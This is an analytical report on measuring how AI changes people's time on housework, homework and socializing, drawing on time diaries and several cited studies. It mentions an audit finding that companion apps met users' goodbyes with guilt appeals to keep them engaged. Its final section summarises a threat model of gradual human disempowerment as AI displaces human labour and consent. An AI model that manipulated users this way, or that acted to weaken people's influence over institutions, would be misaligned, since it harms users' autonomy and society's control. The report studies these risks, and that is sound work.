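Household activities overall made up about the same share of conversations as of time, but thinking work was overrepresented and physical work underrepresented. People asked a lot about repairing cars and appliances, and relatively little about cleaning, laundry and cooking. Caring for household members was also underrepresented. When people asked about chores, they mostly wanted help with planning and organizing.

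### Why a share of conversations is not a share of time

An activity can account for a large share of AI conversations but very little of people's time. Suppose 100 people spend a combined 4,300 minutes a day cooking and 30 minutes on government forms. Ten of them ask AI for a recipe and one asks about a form. Forms then make up 9 percent of the conversations but only 0.7 percent of the time spent on the two activities, a thirteenfold difference. If AI halved the time spent on forms, the average person would save 9 seconds a day.

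Conversations also vary in length, and one about a tax return may last much longer than one about boiling an egg. A topic's share of conversations can change even if people ask about it as often as before. If cooking accounts for 10 of 100 conversations and people start 100 new ones about other subjects, its share falls from 10 to 5 percent. The number of conversations per user about a topic would be more informative for tracking change than the topic's share.

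Iscenko and colleagues' conclusion that AI gives people access to help when offices are closed is also weaker than it looks. Nearly half of ATLAS's conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters took place outside weekday office hours. But weekdays from 9 to 5 make up only 24 percent of the week, or 36 percent of waking hours for someone who sleeps eight hours a night, so people asked these questions more often per hour when the offices were open. Some may have been using AI to prepare for a call or an appointment, or to avoid one.

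Google is reporting on its own product, and it chose which data to include. Gemini models sorted the conversations and also wrote the ones used to test the sorting, which may have made the test easier. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because only Google has the logs. Coyle and colleagues are not fully independent commentators either, since Mihai Codreanu also co-wrote the ATLAS report and Diane Coyle reviewed it.

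### What ChatGPT adopters did on their home computers

Blank and colleagues could see what else people did online because their data cover all browsing on a household's computer. Comscore, an audience measurement company, collects the data from households that install its tracking software in exchange for rewards such as free programs. The researchers used a language model to sort 160,000 websites by purpose. Google's search engine and Amazon counted as productive, Facebook and Instagram as leisure, and YouTube as mixed.

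As with appliances, comparing adopters with other households could mislead, because losing a job may lead someone both to start using ChatGPT for cover letters and to spend more time on job sites. Blank and colleagues therefore used browsing from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict who would adopt it. They scored each household's exposure as the share of its browsing time spent on sites whose main functions ChatGPT could largely perform, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. They then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in 42,886 households, adjusting for age, income, metropolitan area and the broad kinds of sites each household had visited.

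This method is called instrumental variables, and its main result comes from dividing one small number by another. A one-unit rise in the logarithm of the exposure score was associated with a 1.9-point rise in the percentage of households that had used ChatGPT, and with about 2.9 percent more leisure browsing. If ChatGPT caused all the extra browsing, its effect on each adopting household was

0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5

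on a logarithmic scale, which means about 4.5 times as much leisure browsing.

Dividing by 0.019 multiplies any error more than fiftyfold. For example, the estimate would fall from 4.5 times to about 2.7 if more-exposed households would have increased their leisure browsing by 1 percent anyway. This could happen if a teenager who used study sites during the pandemic had since left school. The researchers found no sign that more-exposed households were already changing differently in the year before ChatGPT's release, which makes this kind of error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

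The results are also imprecise. The 95 percent range for leisure browsing runs from an 11 percent increase to an eighteenfold increase. For productive browsing, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of almost two-thirds to a near tripling, though Blank and colleagues describe it as unchanged.

Other evidence in the study suggests that people use ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks. About 80 percent of browsing time in the half-hour windows around ChatGPT use went to productive sites. Households that adopted it spent a smaller share of their browsing on search engines and news, and a larger share on games.

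### The estimate that AI makes online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient

Blank and colleagues used these changes in browsing to estimate efficiency, adapting the leisure Engel curves that Aguiar and colleagues used for video games. They compared rainy periods, when people stay in and browse more, with drier ones to see how people use extra time online. When total browsing rose by 1 percent, productive browsing rose by 0.93 percent and leisure browsing by 1.37 percent.

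1. Productive browsing normally grows 0.68 times as fast as leisure browsing (0.93 ÷ 1.37).
2. Leisure browsing rose by 1.51 on the logarithmic scale after households adopted ChatGPT, so productive browsing should have risen by about 1.02.
3. It actually rose by 0.01. The gap of 1.01 means that households would have spent about 176 percent more time on productive browsing than they did. The model attributes this gap to greater efficiency.
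4. If leisure sites also became more efficient, half as much as productive ones, the figure falls to 76 percent.

The 76 to 176 percent is what the paper calls a "scaled" gain, not the increase in people's speed. In the model, greater efficiency only slightly reduces the time spent on productive tasks, because people respond by doing more of them. The elasticity described earlier is 0.84 in the paper's preferred case, so doubling the speed of a task cuts the time spent on it by only about 11 percent. Explaining the large gap in browsing time therefore requires a very large increase in speed. Undoing the scaling with the same assumptions implies that people became between 32 and 520 times as efficient, which is not believable for productive browsing as a whole. This is another sign that the estimated rise in leisure browsing is far too high.

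The result is also sensitive to assumptions, and other values that Blank and colleagues consider possible give a scaled gain of as little as 1 percent. Iscenko and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing time savings of 43 to 64 percent. Treating 76 and 176 percent as ordinary increases in speed gives the same percentages, so these savings figures shouldn't be used to predict changes in the time people record in diaries.

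The data leave out phones and everything people do offline. By the end of 2024, only 16 percent of households in the panel had used ChatGPT, while 34 percent of people in a survey that year by Bick and colleagues had used generative AI outside work. A family that used ChatGPT only on its phones would count as a non-adopter. If people moved some of their scrolling from a phone to a computer, their leisure would appear to rise even though it had not changed. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* reports that the researchers caution against drawing conclusions from the findings about unpaid time as a whole.

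### Combining logs with diaries

Linking usage logs to time diaries could show what AI adopters gave up for their extra leisure browsing and how accurately people report AI use. Researchers could ask people who already share their browsing records to share their phone data too, and to keep a diary on the same weekday in two successive years.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 1,000 people keep both diaries, 300 of them start using AI in between, and each person's two diaries have a correlation of 0.3. With the same standard deviation for cooking as before, the study could detect a difference of about 13 minutes between adopters and the rest. With 10,000 people, it could detect a difference of about 4 minutes. Linking the diaries would not make adoption random, so the researchers would still need something like the 2021 exposure score.

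A cheaper option is to use logs to decide what to test in ATUS. The Gemini conversations suggest that AI helps with household management more than with cleaning. An analyst could predict that time spent on household management will fall but time spent cleaning will not. If time spent on household management has a standard deviation of 34 minutes, ATUS could detect a fall of about 2 minutes, or a fifth of the average, between two years. A fall in both activities would point to some other cause, such as smaller homes or longer working hours.

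### Putting a value on unpaid work

Economists usually value household production by multiplying the hours people spend on it by the wage of someone they could hire instead. The Bureau of Economic Analysis uses $12.02 an hour, according to Iscenko and colleagues, who did not adjust the figure for recent inflation. By their count, the average American spends 17.8 hours a week on cooking, cleaning, shopping, childcare and similar work. The table shows their estimates of what AI could save.

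| Assumed saving | Minutes a week per person | Value a year, all US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 5 | $15 billion |
| 2% | About 21 | Just under $60 billion |
| 5% | About 53 | $149 billion |

The percentages are assumptions, since nobody has measured how much time AI saves on this work. According to the report's summary, saving half an hour a week could be worth about $100 billion, but the method used for the table gives about $84 billion.

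Valuing housework by the hours it takes understates output when technology makes the work faster. If Ruth spends 45 minutes on dinner, the method values her work at $9. If an AI meal planner cuts this to 30 minutes, the value falls to $6, although the family eats the same dinner. National accounts that used this method would show household production shrinking as it became more efficient. As with laundry, counting output would help correct this.

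Valuation is more useful for detecting work that moves between the market and the home. Suppose a family pays an accountant $200 to prepare its tax return, then starts doing it with AI in three hours. The $200 disappears from gross domestic product (GDP), which leaves out unpaid work. Accounts that include household production would add back $36 for the family's three hours. This would understate the value of the tax return but show that people had taken over some of the work. The potential for such shifts has grown. Coyle and colleagues report that the share of US nonfarm employment in eight types of service that households could provide for themselves, including childcare, home healthcare and food services, rose from about 11 percent in 1990 to 15.7 percent in 2025.

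To tell whether AI has replaced human work or moved it, analysts need to compare unpaid time with paid hours in the matching service.

| What happens | Unpaid time | Paid hours in the matching service |
|---|---|---|
| Families do their own taxes with AI instead of hiring an accountant | Rises | Fall |
| Families use AI to find and book a cleaner instead of cleaning | Falls | Rise |
| AI prepares tax returns that families and accountants used to prepare | Falls | Fall |

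Human time clearly falls on both sides only in the last case. In the first, total human time rises if the family now spends three hours on a tax return that used to take the accountant two.

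## Study and homework

Students can use AI to complete homework without learning what it is meant to teach. Time diaries can show whether students spend less time on homework, but not whether they learn less. ATUS also interviews too few students to detect most year-to-year changes. The most direct evidence on AI and study time comes from a homework platform in China, where students who took up AI finished assignments 30 percent faster and then did worse in exams.

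### What the education codes cover

Education in ATUS includes attending class, doing homework or research for a class, handling paperwork such as registration, and taking part in high school activities other than sports. People aged 15 and over averaged 26 minutes a day on these activities in 2025, including 12 minutes of homework and research, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*. Only 6.5 percent of people did any homework on the diary day, and they spent an average of 3.1 hours on it.

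Time use surveys record a lot of learning under codes other than education. Job training counts as work, and reading for personal interest, which takes up more of the average day than homework, counts as leisure. If someone learns Spanish from a chatbot before a holiday, without enrolling in a course, that time would probably count as leisure computer use. If they would otherwise have taken an evening class, recorded education time would fall even though they were still studying.

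### How many students ATUS interviews

Because ATUS starts at age 15, it includes almost nobody below high school. Japan's survey starts at age 10.

The number of older students is also small. *The Falling Time Cost of College* (Babcock and Marks, 2010) found 862 college students in the 2003 ATUS, which had more than three times as many respondents as the 2025 survey. Only 363 of them were full-time students whose diary day fell in term. At the same rate, the 2025 survey would include about 250 college students. About 160 of them would have a diary day in term, and about 100 of those would be full-time. People aged 15 to 17 make up a little under 5 percent of the population that ATUS covers, so they should account for about 280 diaries, including about 230 from September to June.

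The table applies the earlier method for calculating the minimum detectable change, with assumed standard deviations of 90, 130 and 110 minutes.

| Group | Term-time diaries in 2025 (estimate) | Minimum detectable change in homework, one year with another |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 17 | 230 | 29 minutes a day |
| Full-time college students | 100 | 63 minutes a day |
| Ages 15 to 17 and all college students | 390 | 27 minutes a day |

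A 29-minute threshold is about half of high school students' usual homework time, so analysts pool several years of data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per weekday spent by high school students in various activities* combined diaries from 2006 to 2010. Pooling four years on each side of the comparison would lower the threshold for ages 15 to 17 to about 14 minutes.

Term dates affect estimates of study time because surveys collect students' diaries all year, including during holidays. In the summer of 2003, about 90 percent of college students reported no time in class. Babcock and Marks calculated that college students averaged 14.2 hours a week of class and study across the whole year, but 23.7 hours when part-time students and the main holidays were excluded.

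The federal shutdown of 2025 creates a similar problem, since the missing diaries come from the middle of the fall term. Diaries from the following weeks stand in for them, and those weeks include Thanksgiving and much of the winter break. On a typical calendar, schools close on about one in four weekdays in that period, compared with one in six from October through December. The 2025 averages therefore probably understate study time.

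### The fall in college study time before AI

Full-time students at four-year American colleges spent about 40 hours a week on class and study in 1961 and about 27 in 2003. The 1961 total is partly an estimate, because that year's survey did not cover class time and Babcock and Marks used a figure from 1981 instead. The figures for study outside class are more reliable, and they fell from 24.4 hours a week to 14.4 after an adjustment for differences in question wording.

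| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The surveys asked different questions | Give students in four large classes randomly chosen versions | Wording accounts for about 1 hour of an 11-hour fall |
| Different people go to college | Adjust for sex, race, age and father's education | Explains none of the fall |
| More students have jobs | Look only at students without jobs | Study fell from 25.2 to 14.8 hours |
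| Students choose easier subjects | Compare students within each subject | Study fell in every one, including engineering (27.0 to 18.5 hours) |
| Full-time students take fewer courses | Check credits earned in 2003–04 | About 31 a year, enough to graduate in four years |

Babcock and Marks don't settle on a cause for the decline in study time. They mention that word processors may have made term papers quicker to write, and that colleges may have relaxed their standards to attract students. Word processors can't explain most of the decline, because about three-quarters of it had happened by 1981, when few students had a computer.

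High school students, by contrast, spent more time on homework. Pew Research Center's *The way U.S. teens spend their time is changing* (2019) used school-year diaries and found that 15- to 17-year-olds averaged 30 minutes of homework a day in the mid-1990s, 44 minutes in 2003–06 and an hour in 2014–17. Study time can change a lot in either direction without AI, so a fall after 2022 is weak evidence that AI caused it.

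### Homework since ChatGPT

Homework time has fallen recently. In Monitoring the Future, a long-running survey of American teenagers, tenth graders averaged 60 minutes of homework a day in 2021 and 47 in 2023 (Heubeck 2025, *Are Students ‘Quiet Quitting’?*). The psychologist Jean Twenge points out that the decline began before ChatGPT was available (Jacobs 2024, *Teens are doing less homework, earning higher grades*).

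The survey also can't show whether homework time fell because students used AI to do the work or because teachers assigned less of it. Heubeck writes that many teachers now assign less, partly because students could use AI to cheat. AI would then have reduced homework time without doing any of the homework, which is not displacement as defined here.

The OECD's PISA study of 15-year-olds found a similar trend. In 2025, students reported an average of about 1.4 hours of homework a day across OECD countries. *Student school life and beyond* puts the decline since 2022 at 11 percent, or roughly 10 minutes a day. These figures come from stylized questions rather than time diaries.

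There seems to be no published analysis of ATUS that follows students' term-time homework from before ChatGPT to 2025. Nor has any national diary survey reported how many minutes students spend studying with AI. The recent surveys mostly count users:

- A Pew survey of 1,458 American teenagers and their parents in fall 2025 found that 54 percent of teenagers used AI for schoolwork, as Angelo (2026), in *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*, reports. Futurism adds that only 10 percent used it for all or most of their work.
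- RAND found that the share of students using AI for homework, from middle school to college, rose from 48 percent in May 2025 to 62 percent in December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026).
- In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era*, released in August 2026, 70 percent of more than 1,000 teenagers used AI for schoolwork. Nearly two-thirds of those users did so in ways that offload critical thinking.

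The three surveys cover different ages and ask different questions, so the difference between 54 and 70 percent does not measure growth. RAND's two figures are better evidence of a rise.

Some of education's outsized share of the conversations in Google's ATLAS data would be expected even if AI had no special appeal for studying. Iscenko and colleagues took their sample in April, when most schools are in session, while annual ATUS averages include the summer. Students may also be overrepresented among AI users. Suppose they make up 10 percent of the population but 20 percent of users. Education's share of conversations would then be about double its share of time, even if each person asked about every activity in proportion to the time they spent on it.

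### Timing homework on a school platform

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) measured homework time from the records of a digital platform rather than from students' memories. They studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, whose schools set weekly assignments on the platform. It recorded when each student opened and submitted an assignment. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI, after teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps. The researchers then compared how results changed for students who had started using AI and for those who never did.

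After six months of AI use, the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Homework scores rose by 18 percent, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent. With one assignment a week in each of seven to nine subjects, the time saved is 19 to 24 minutes a day. If every American high school student cut homework time by that much, detecting the change in ATUS would take about two years of diaries from before it and two years from after. If only half of them did, it would take about seven years of diaries from each period.

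The exam result is surprisingly large, at 1.4 standard deviations of students' average scores, enough to move a student from the middle of the year group to roughly the bottom tenth. This is partly because averages across subjects vary less than scores in a single subject. Measured in standard deviations of single-subject scores, the effect is about half as big. The students also chose when to start using AI. Losing interest in school might have led a student both to use AI and to do worse in exams, and the comparison would attribute the whole decline to AI.

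The timings are a reasonable proxy for time spent working, though they include any breaks a student took before submitting. They also helped to identify which students were having AI do the work. About 81 percent of AI users finished much faster than even the quickest non-users while scoring well, and the exam losses were concentrated in this group. AI users who took as long as non-users had similar exam scores to them, which suggests that how students used AI mattered more than whether they used it.

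### When the same study time produces different results

An experiment can avoid the problem that students choose for themselves whether to use AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI and barred the rest from using it. All the students then took a test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, also without AI.

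Students with access to AI spent as long on the task as the others, but they spent 12 percent less of that time writing and 10 percent more reading and searching. Their essays were hardly better while they had AI. On the first test they scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent, and a week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their second essays were also clearer and more relevant.

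A time diary would have recorded up to 35 minutes of homework for both groups but not the difference in learning. The experiment is weaker evidence that AI leaves study time unchanged, because students could not go past 35 minutes and had to stay in the room for most of the hour even if they finished early. They therefore had little reason to hurry, whereas a student at home can go out after finishing early.

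The benefits also depended on how students used AI. Students who mainly asked it to explain things kept their test gains, while those who had it draft their essays wrote better ones at first, but the improvement was gone a week later. Students chose how to use AI, so some of this difference may be due to differences between the students themselves.

AI help can also leave students worse off. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with about 1,000 Turkish high school students. As Strömberg and colleagues describe it, a chatbot that could give direct answers to math problems improved students' practice scores but lowered their scores by 17 percent on a closed-book exam in the same 90-minute session. The time a student spends on homework and the quality of the finished work are not reliable measures of what the student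 has learned.

### What to collect alongside a diary

The most useful addition to time use data is a test that students take without AI and repeat some weeks later. If homework time falls and unaided scores do not, students may be learning more efficiently. If both fall, AI may be doing work that students needed to do themselves, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

ATUS interviews people by telephone and can't easily test them, but school surveys can. PISA students sit a supervised test and fill in a questionnaire, so adding a one-day diary for some of them would link study time, AI use and unaided performance in the same person. If students were sampled independently, 400 AI users and 400 non-users would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in test scores. The survey would need more students than that because classmates tend to be alike. OECD already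 reports that students who don't use chatbots for specific school tasks do better in science in most countries, but a gap alone would not show that AI caused it, because weaker students may be the ones who turn to AI for help.

The diary needs two extra questions. The first is how much homework teachers had set for that day, which would help separate a lighter workload from work that students skipped or handed over. The second is whether AI explained the material, checked the student's work or produced the answer. Researchers should also record the school's term dates and, where homework is online, ask permission to use the platform's timestamps. Repeating the tests every year would matter more than perfecting the first round, because students are still changing how they use AI. Strömberg and colleagues found that the exam penalty after five months of AI use shrank from about 25 percent in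 early 2023 to about 16 percent by June 2025.

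## Socializing and time spent with AI companions

Americans socialize less than they did a decade ago, but the decline began before most people had used a chatbot. In 2015, 38 percent of people aged 15 and over socialized as a primary activity on an average day, and the average for the whole age group was 41 minutes. By 2025, the figures were 30 percent and 35 minutes. AI companions, chatbots that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support, may still be taking time from human contact. Studies of their users conflict, and the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) can't distinguish time spent with an AI companion from time spent on social media.

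The drop in participation accounts for more than the whole fall. People who socialized averaged 107 minutes in 2015 and 115 in 2025, so the split into participation and duration gives

participation: (30.4% − 38.1%) × 111 minutes = −8.5 minutes

duration: 34.3% × 8.4 minutes = +2.9 minutes

As in the homework example, the average could rise without anyone staying longer with their friends. That would happen if the people who stopped socializing had made shorter visits, averaging about 74 minutes.

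Marketplace's *Latest time use survey shows Americans are spending more time at home* reports that participation fell by 8 percent between 2014 and 2024. It fell by 8 percentage points, a relative decline of about a fifth.

### When the fall happened

The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics releases for 2015, 2019, 2021, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Share who socialized that day | Minutes, everyone | Minutes, those who socialized |
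|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 38.1% | 41 | 107 |
| 2019 | 34.8% | 38 | 110 |
| 2021 | 29.1% | 34 | 118 |
| 2022 | 28.7% | 34 | 117 |
| 2023 | 29.2% | 34 | 118 |
| 2024 | 30% | 35 | About 117 |
| 2025 | 30.4% | 35 | 115 |

Participation fell by 3.3 points in the four years before the pandemic and by another 5.7 points between 2019 and 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when socializing was at its lowest level in the table. Participation has since risen by 1.7 points, which is too small to distinguish reliably from chance in ATUS data.

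Flat socializing time since 2022 is weak evidence that AI has had no effect. Socializing might otherwise have returned to its 2019 level after the pandemic, and AI is one of several things that could have prevented that. The effect would have to be large among users to show up in the national average. If 5 percent of people talked to a companion on a given day and each spent 20 fewer minutes with friends as a result, the national average would fall by 1 minute, but ATUS can only detect a change of about 5 minutes or more.

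The decline also began before the period the table covers. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) reports that time spent socializing fell from 45 to 35 minutes over 20 years, and from an hour to 35 minutes among people aged 15 to 24. It lists suspected causes including smartphones, remote work, larger televisions, food delivery, and the closure of libraries, coffee shops and churches.

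The diaries are evidence against two of these being the main cause. If remote work were responsible, socializing should have fallen mostly on weekdays, but between 2015 and 2025 it fell by 14 percent on weekdays and by the same percentage on weekends and holidays. This doesn't rule out remote work, because remote workers might also make fewer friends to see at weekends. Television is even less likely, because viewing as a primary activity fell by about 10 minutes a day over the same decade.

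### Socializing, company and time alone

"Socializing and communicating" covers only face-to-face conversation and hosting or attending social events, and only when the respondent names one of these as the main activity. Ruth spent 240 minutes of Monday evening with her husband or daughter, but only 40 of them count as socializing.

To measure how much company people have, analysts can use the diary question about who was with the respondent. Time spent with other people can change differently from time recorded as socializing.

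| What Ruth does | Activity category | Company recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with her husband at home | Socializing | Husband |
| Watches a film with a friend | Television | Friend |
| Texts a friend from her bedroom | Telephone calls, mail and email | Alone |
| Chats with an AI companion in her bedroom | Probably leisure computer use | Alone |
| Chats with an AI companion on the sofa beside her husband | Probably leisure computer use | Husband |

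In the last case, neither measure would show that she was paying attention to the AI instead of her husband. *Studying Americans' Social Lives Using IPUMS ATUS Data* (Rinderknecht and Pastoor, 2026) warns researchers that the company question records who was physically present, not whether anyone interacted. A couple who eat dinner in silence while looking at their phones count as together, and someone on a two-hour video call with a sister counts as alone.

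Calls and messages fall in a separate category that also includes reading household mail. It averaged about 10 minutes a day in 2015 and 11 in 2025. Even if the whole increase were conversation, it would replace less than a third of the lost socializing.

Rinderknecht and Pastoor report that time alone is rising too, but estimates depend on how analysts treat missing answers. They write that respondents report their company for all activities, but interviewers generally skip the question for sleep and other personal care, which took up 9.8 hours of the average day in 2025. Counting those hours as time alone would more than double the total for most people. It would also create a false trend, because personal care has grown by about 10 minutes a day since 2015, mostly through longer sleep. It is safer to leave out personal care and report time alone as a share of the hours for which company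 is known.

The diary also doesn't identify individual friends. If a respondent sees a film with a friend and later goes to the park with a friend, researchers can't tell whether it was the same person. The diary does identify individual household members, so a researcher could measure how much of the day a respondent spent with a daughter who lives with her, but not how much she spent with her closest friend.

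The survey's occasional well-being module comes closer to measuring interaction. The interviewer asks whether the respondent was interacting with anyone, including by phone, during three randomly chosen activities. The question would catch the couple at dinner and the sister on the video call. If the Bureau used it again, it would need to specify whether an AI counts as "anyone", because some users of AI companions would answer yes.

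### Where time with a companion would be coded

The Bureau has published no coding rule for AI companions. As with the widower in the earlier example, the time would probably count as leisure computer use, depending on how people described what they were doing. Someone acting out a story with a chatbot character might say they were playing a game. Someone having a romantic or sexual conversation might call it private, in which case the time would count as personal care. They might also refuse to describe it, which would leave a gap in the diary.

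The published figures combine games with leisure computer use, so time with an AI companion would count toward the same total even if the user reported it as playing a game. That total, which includes board games, video games and social media, rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025. People aged 15 to 19 spent the most time on these activities, at 1.5 hours a day.

As with socializing, most of the change in time spent on games and leisure computing came before ChatGPT's release. Between May and December 2020, people spent 10 more minutes a day on these activities than in the same months of 2019, and 7 fewer minutes socializing in person, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau's *Time spent in leisure and sports activities, 2022* (2023) reports a daily total of 34 minutes for games and leisure computing in 2022. That total has risen by 3 minutes since ChatGPT's release,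 about half the smallest change ATUS could reliably detect.

AI companions could account for all of those 3 minutes or none of them. The average would rise by 3 minutes if 5 percent of people spent an hour a day with a companion, or if everyone spent 3 more minutes a day scrolling through social media. A rise in this category also need not reduce time spent with friends. Total leisure time hardly changed between 2015 and 2025, and the fall in television viewing was almost large enough to offset the increase in gaming and computer use.

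### What studies of companion users have found

Most of the evidence therefore comes from studies of users themselves. One of the longest, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), follows users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, invented friends and romantic partners. It surveyed 1,182 American users between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for company and how much they confided in them. The second survey also asked how much time people spent interacting with others in person.

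Heavier chatbot users spent less time with other people. The standardized association was −0.17, meaning that someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use tended to be 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with people. If in-person time had a standard deviation of two hours a day, that would be about 20 minutes less per day. People who spent less time with others also reported lower well-being.

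In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, lower in-person contact explains less than a third of the link between companion use and lower well-being, though they conclude that it is the main explanation. The path through in-person contact is about −0.02, and −0.06 remains after they account for it. The remainder is no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't show that it is zero.

The study also can't show whether heavy chatbot use or isolation came first, because the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey. Their equation for in-person time adjusts for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used chatbots, but not for how they were faring at the start. Someone who used Character.AI heavily because they were already isolated in 2024 would look the same in the data as someone whom Character.AI had isolated.

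Nearly 63 percent of the original participants dropped out, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues correct for this statistically, but they can adjust only for what they know about the people who left.

A randomized trial avoids the problem that people who choose to use a companion may differ from those who don't. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, randomly assigned people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games over three weeks. It found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants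 and that, four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

The trial and the survey conflict less than they appear to. A trial with 183 people split evenly between two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the association in the Character.AI survey was less than half that size. Three weeks may also be too short for people to drift away from friends, and people assigned a companion may care about it less than those who sought one out.

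The choice of comparison group matters even more for measuring displacement, because both groups had to find time each day for a screen activity. If chatting with Replika took time from friends, the word games probably did too, and comparing the groups would hide that loss. The trial tests whether a companion changes people's social lives more than a word game does. Researchers would need a third group with no assigned activity to find out whether time with a companion replaces time with other people.

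Studies of loneliness disagree as well. Zhang and colleagues cite research by De Freitas and colleagues among the studies suggesting that AI companions reduce loneliness, and research by Folk and Dunn among those linking them to more of it. Both findings could be true of the same person. Talking to a chatbot might make a man feel less lonely one evening and therefore less likely to call his brother. A study that measures only how lonely people feel can't establish whether AI has displaced time they would have spent in contact with others.

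### Telling the lonely from the isolated

Lonely people are likely to seek out AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study of students who used a companion chatbot. Ninety percent of them were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. A survey that compared these users with other students would find them more isolated even if the chatbot had no effect or had helped. The planned ATUS questions on AI would have the same weakness, because ATUS interviews each person once.

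Repeated diaries from the same people would help, as long as they began before the person started using a companion. Suppose the widower keeps a diary every year. In the first, he spends an hour with friends. In the second, after his wife's death, he spends 20 minutes. In the third, he talks to a companion every evening and still spends 20 minutes with friends. A single survey in the third year would find a heavy user with little human contact, but the three diaries show that his time with friends fell before he started using the companion.

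Across many people, the competing explanations predict different sequences.

| Explanation | Contact before starting | Contact after starting, compared with similar non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated people seek out AI | Already low or falling | No further fall |
| AI displaces human contact | Similar to other people's | Falls |
| AI gives people confidence or practice | Often low | Rises |
| Another event causes both | Similar until the event | Falls, whether or not AI had any effect |

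The last row is the hardest to handle. If someone divorces or moves to a new city between two diaries, their social contact drops and their AI use begins at the same time, just as if AI were the cause. Researchers should ask about such events at every round and keep the rounds close together. For similar reasons, Zhang and colleagues recommend at least three rounds, frequent short surveys or continuous logs.

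One diary per round would not be enough, because a person's social life varies so much from day to day. Suppose researchers follow 3,000 people and 300 of them start using an AI companion. If daily socializing has a standard deviation of 80 minutes, and any two of a person's diaries correlate at 0.3, the smallest detectable difference between the 300 new users and everyone else is as follows.

| Diaries per person before and after | Minimum detectable change (minutes a day) |
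|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 6 |

Week-long diaries would be demanding, but Gershuny's British study of the internet used them. The form should record time with people in person, time with people by phone or online, and time talking to an AI, including when any of these happened alongside another activity. It should also include a short loneliness scale, so researchers can see whether changes in loneliness came before or after changes in contact. Teenagers need to be in the sample, but ATUS excludes anyone under 15. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teens had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month.

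Even a long series of diaries can't rule out that people who take up an AI companion were about to socialize less anyway. Researchers could reduce that doubt by, for example, paying a random half of existing users to stop for a month and comparing both groups' diaries. Some lonely users could find this distressing and would need support.

A gentler experiment would change the apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt appeals, which kept people engaged for longer. If a company turned off these messages for a random half of its users, those users would probably spend less time with their companions for a reason unrelated to how lonely they were. Their time diaries would then show whether that time went back to other people, or to television and sleep.

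## Reading the figures as a warning of gradual disempowerment

A fall in the time people spend on work, study or friends doesn't show that they have lost influence over their employers, their government or their culture. Before treating it as a warning of gradual disempowerment, an analyst needs to explain how spending less time on these activities reduces people's influence.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

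Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give such an account in six steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them in line partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy. Institutions also need human labor and thought, which gives them a reason to look after people.
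3. As AI replaces human participation, people's choices carry less weight and institutions need people less.
4. Institutions already reward some behavior that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
6. If these losses build up together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and might eventually struggle even to survive.

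The second step is the least familiar. The table breaks it down into four things that institutions need from people.

| What institutions need | What this gives people | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Workers can strike or quit | Employers have a replacement |
| Taxes | Governments that tax wages want citizens to prosper | Governments tax AI profits instead |
| Consumption | Companies have to make what people want | Companies sell mostly to other companies and to AI systems |
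| Consent | Officials, soldiers and police can refuse orders | Machines carry out the orders |

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or other natural resources, as a partial precedent. Such governments depend less on taxing their citizens and often give them less say. Norway, an exception, stayed democratic after it found oil, though it already had strong institutions by then.

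Disempowerment can also be relative, where people grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks, or absolute, where they can no longer meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice in a time diary, because people's days might still be very pleasant.

### The metrics they propose

| Area | Proposed metrics | What diaries could add |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labor's and AI's shares of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, AI spending without human supervision | Hours of paid work |
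| Culture | The share of popular content that AI produces, how common and deep human–AI relationships are, how easily AI changes people's views | Time spent with AI companions |
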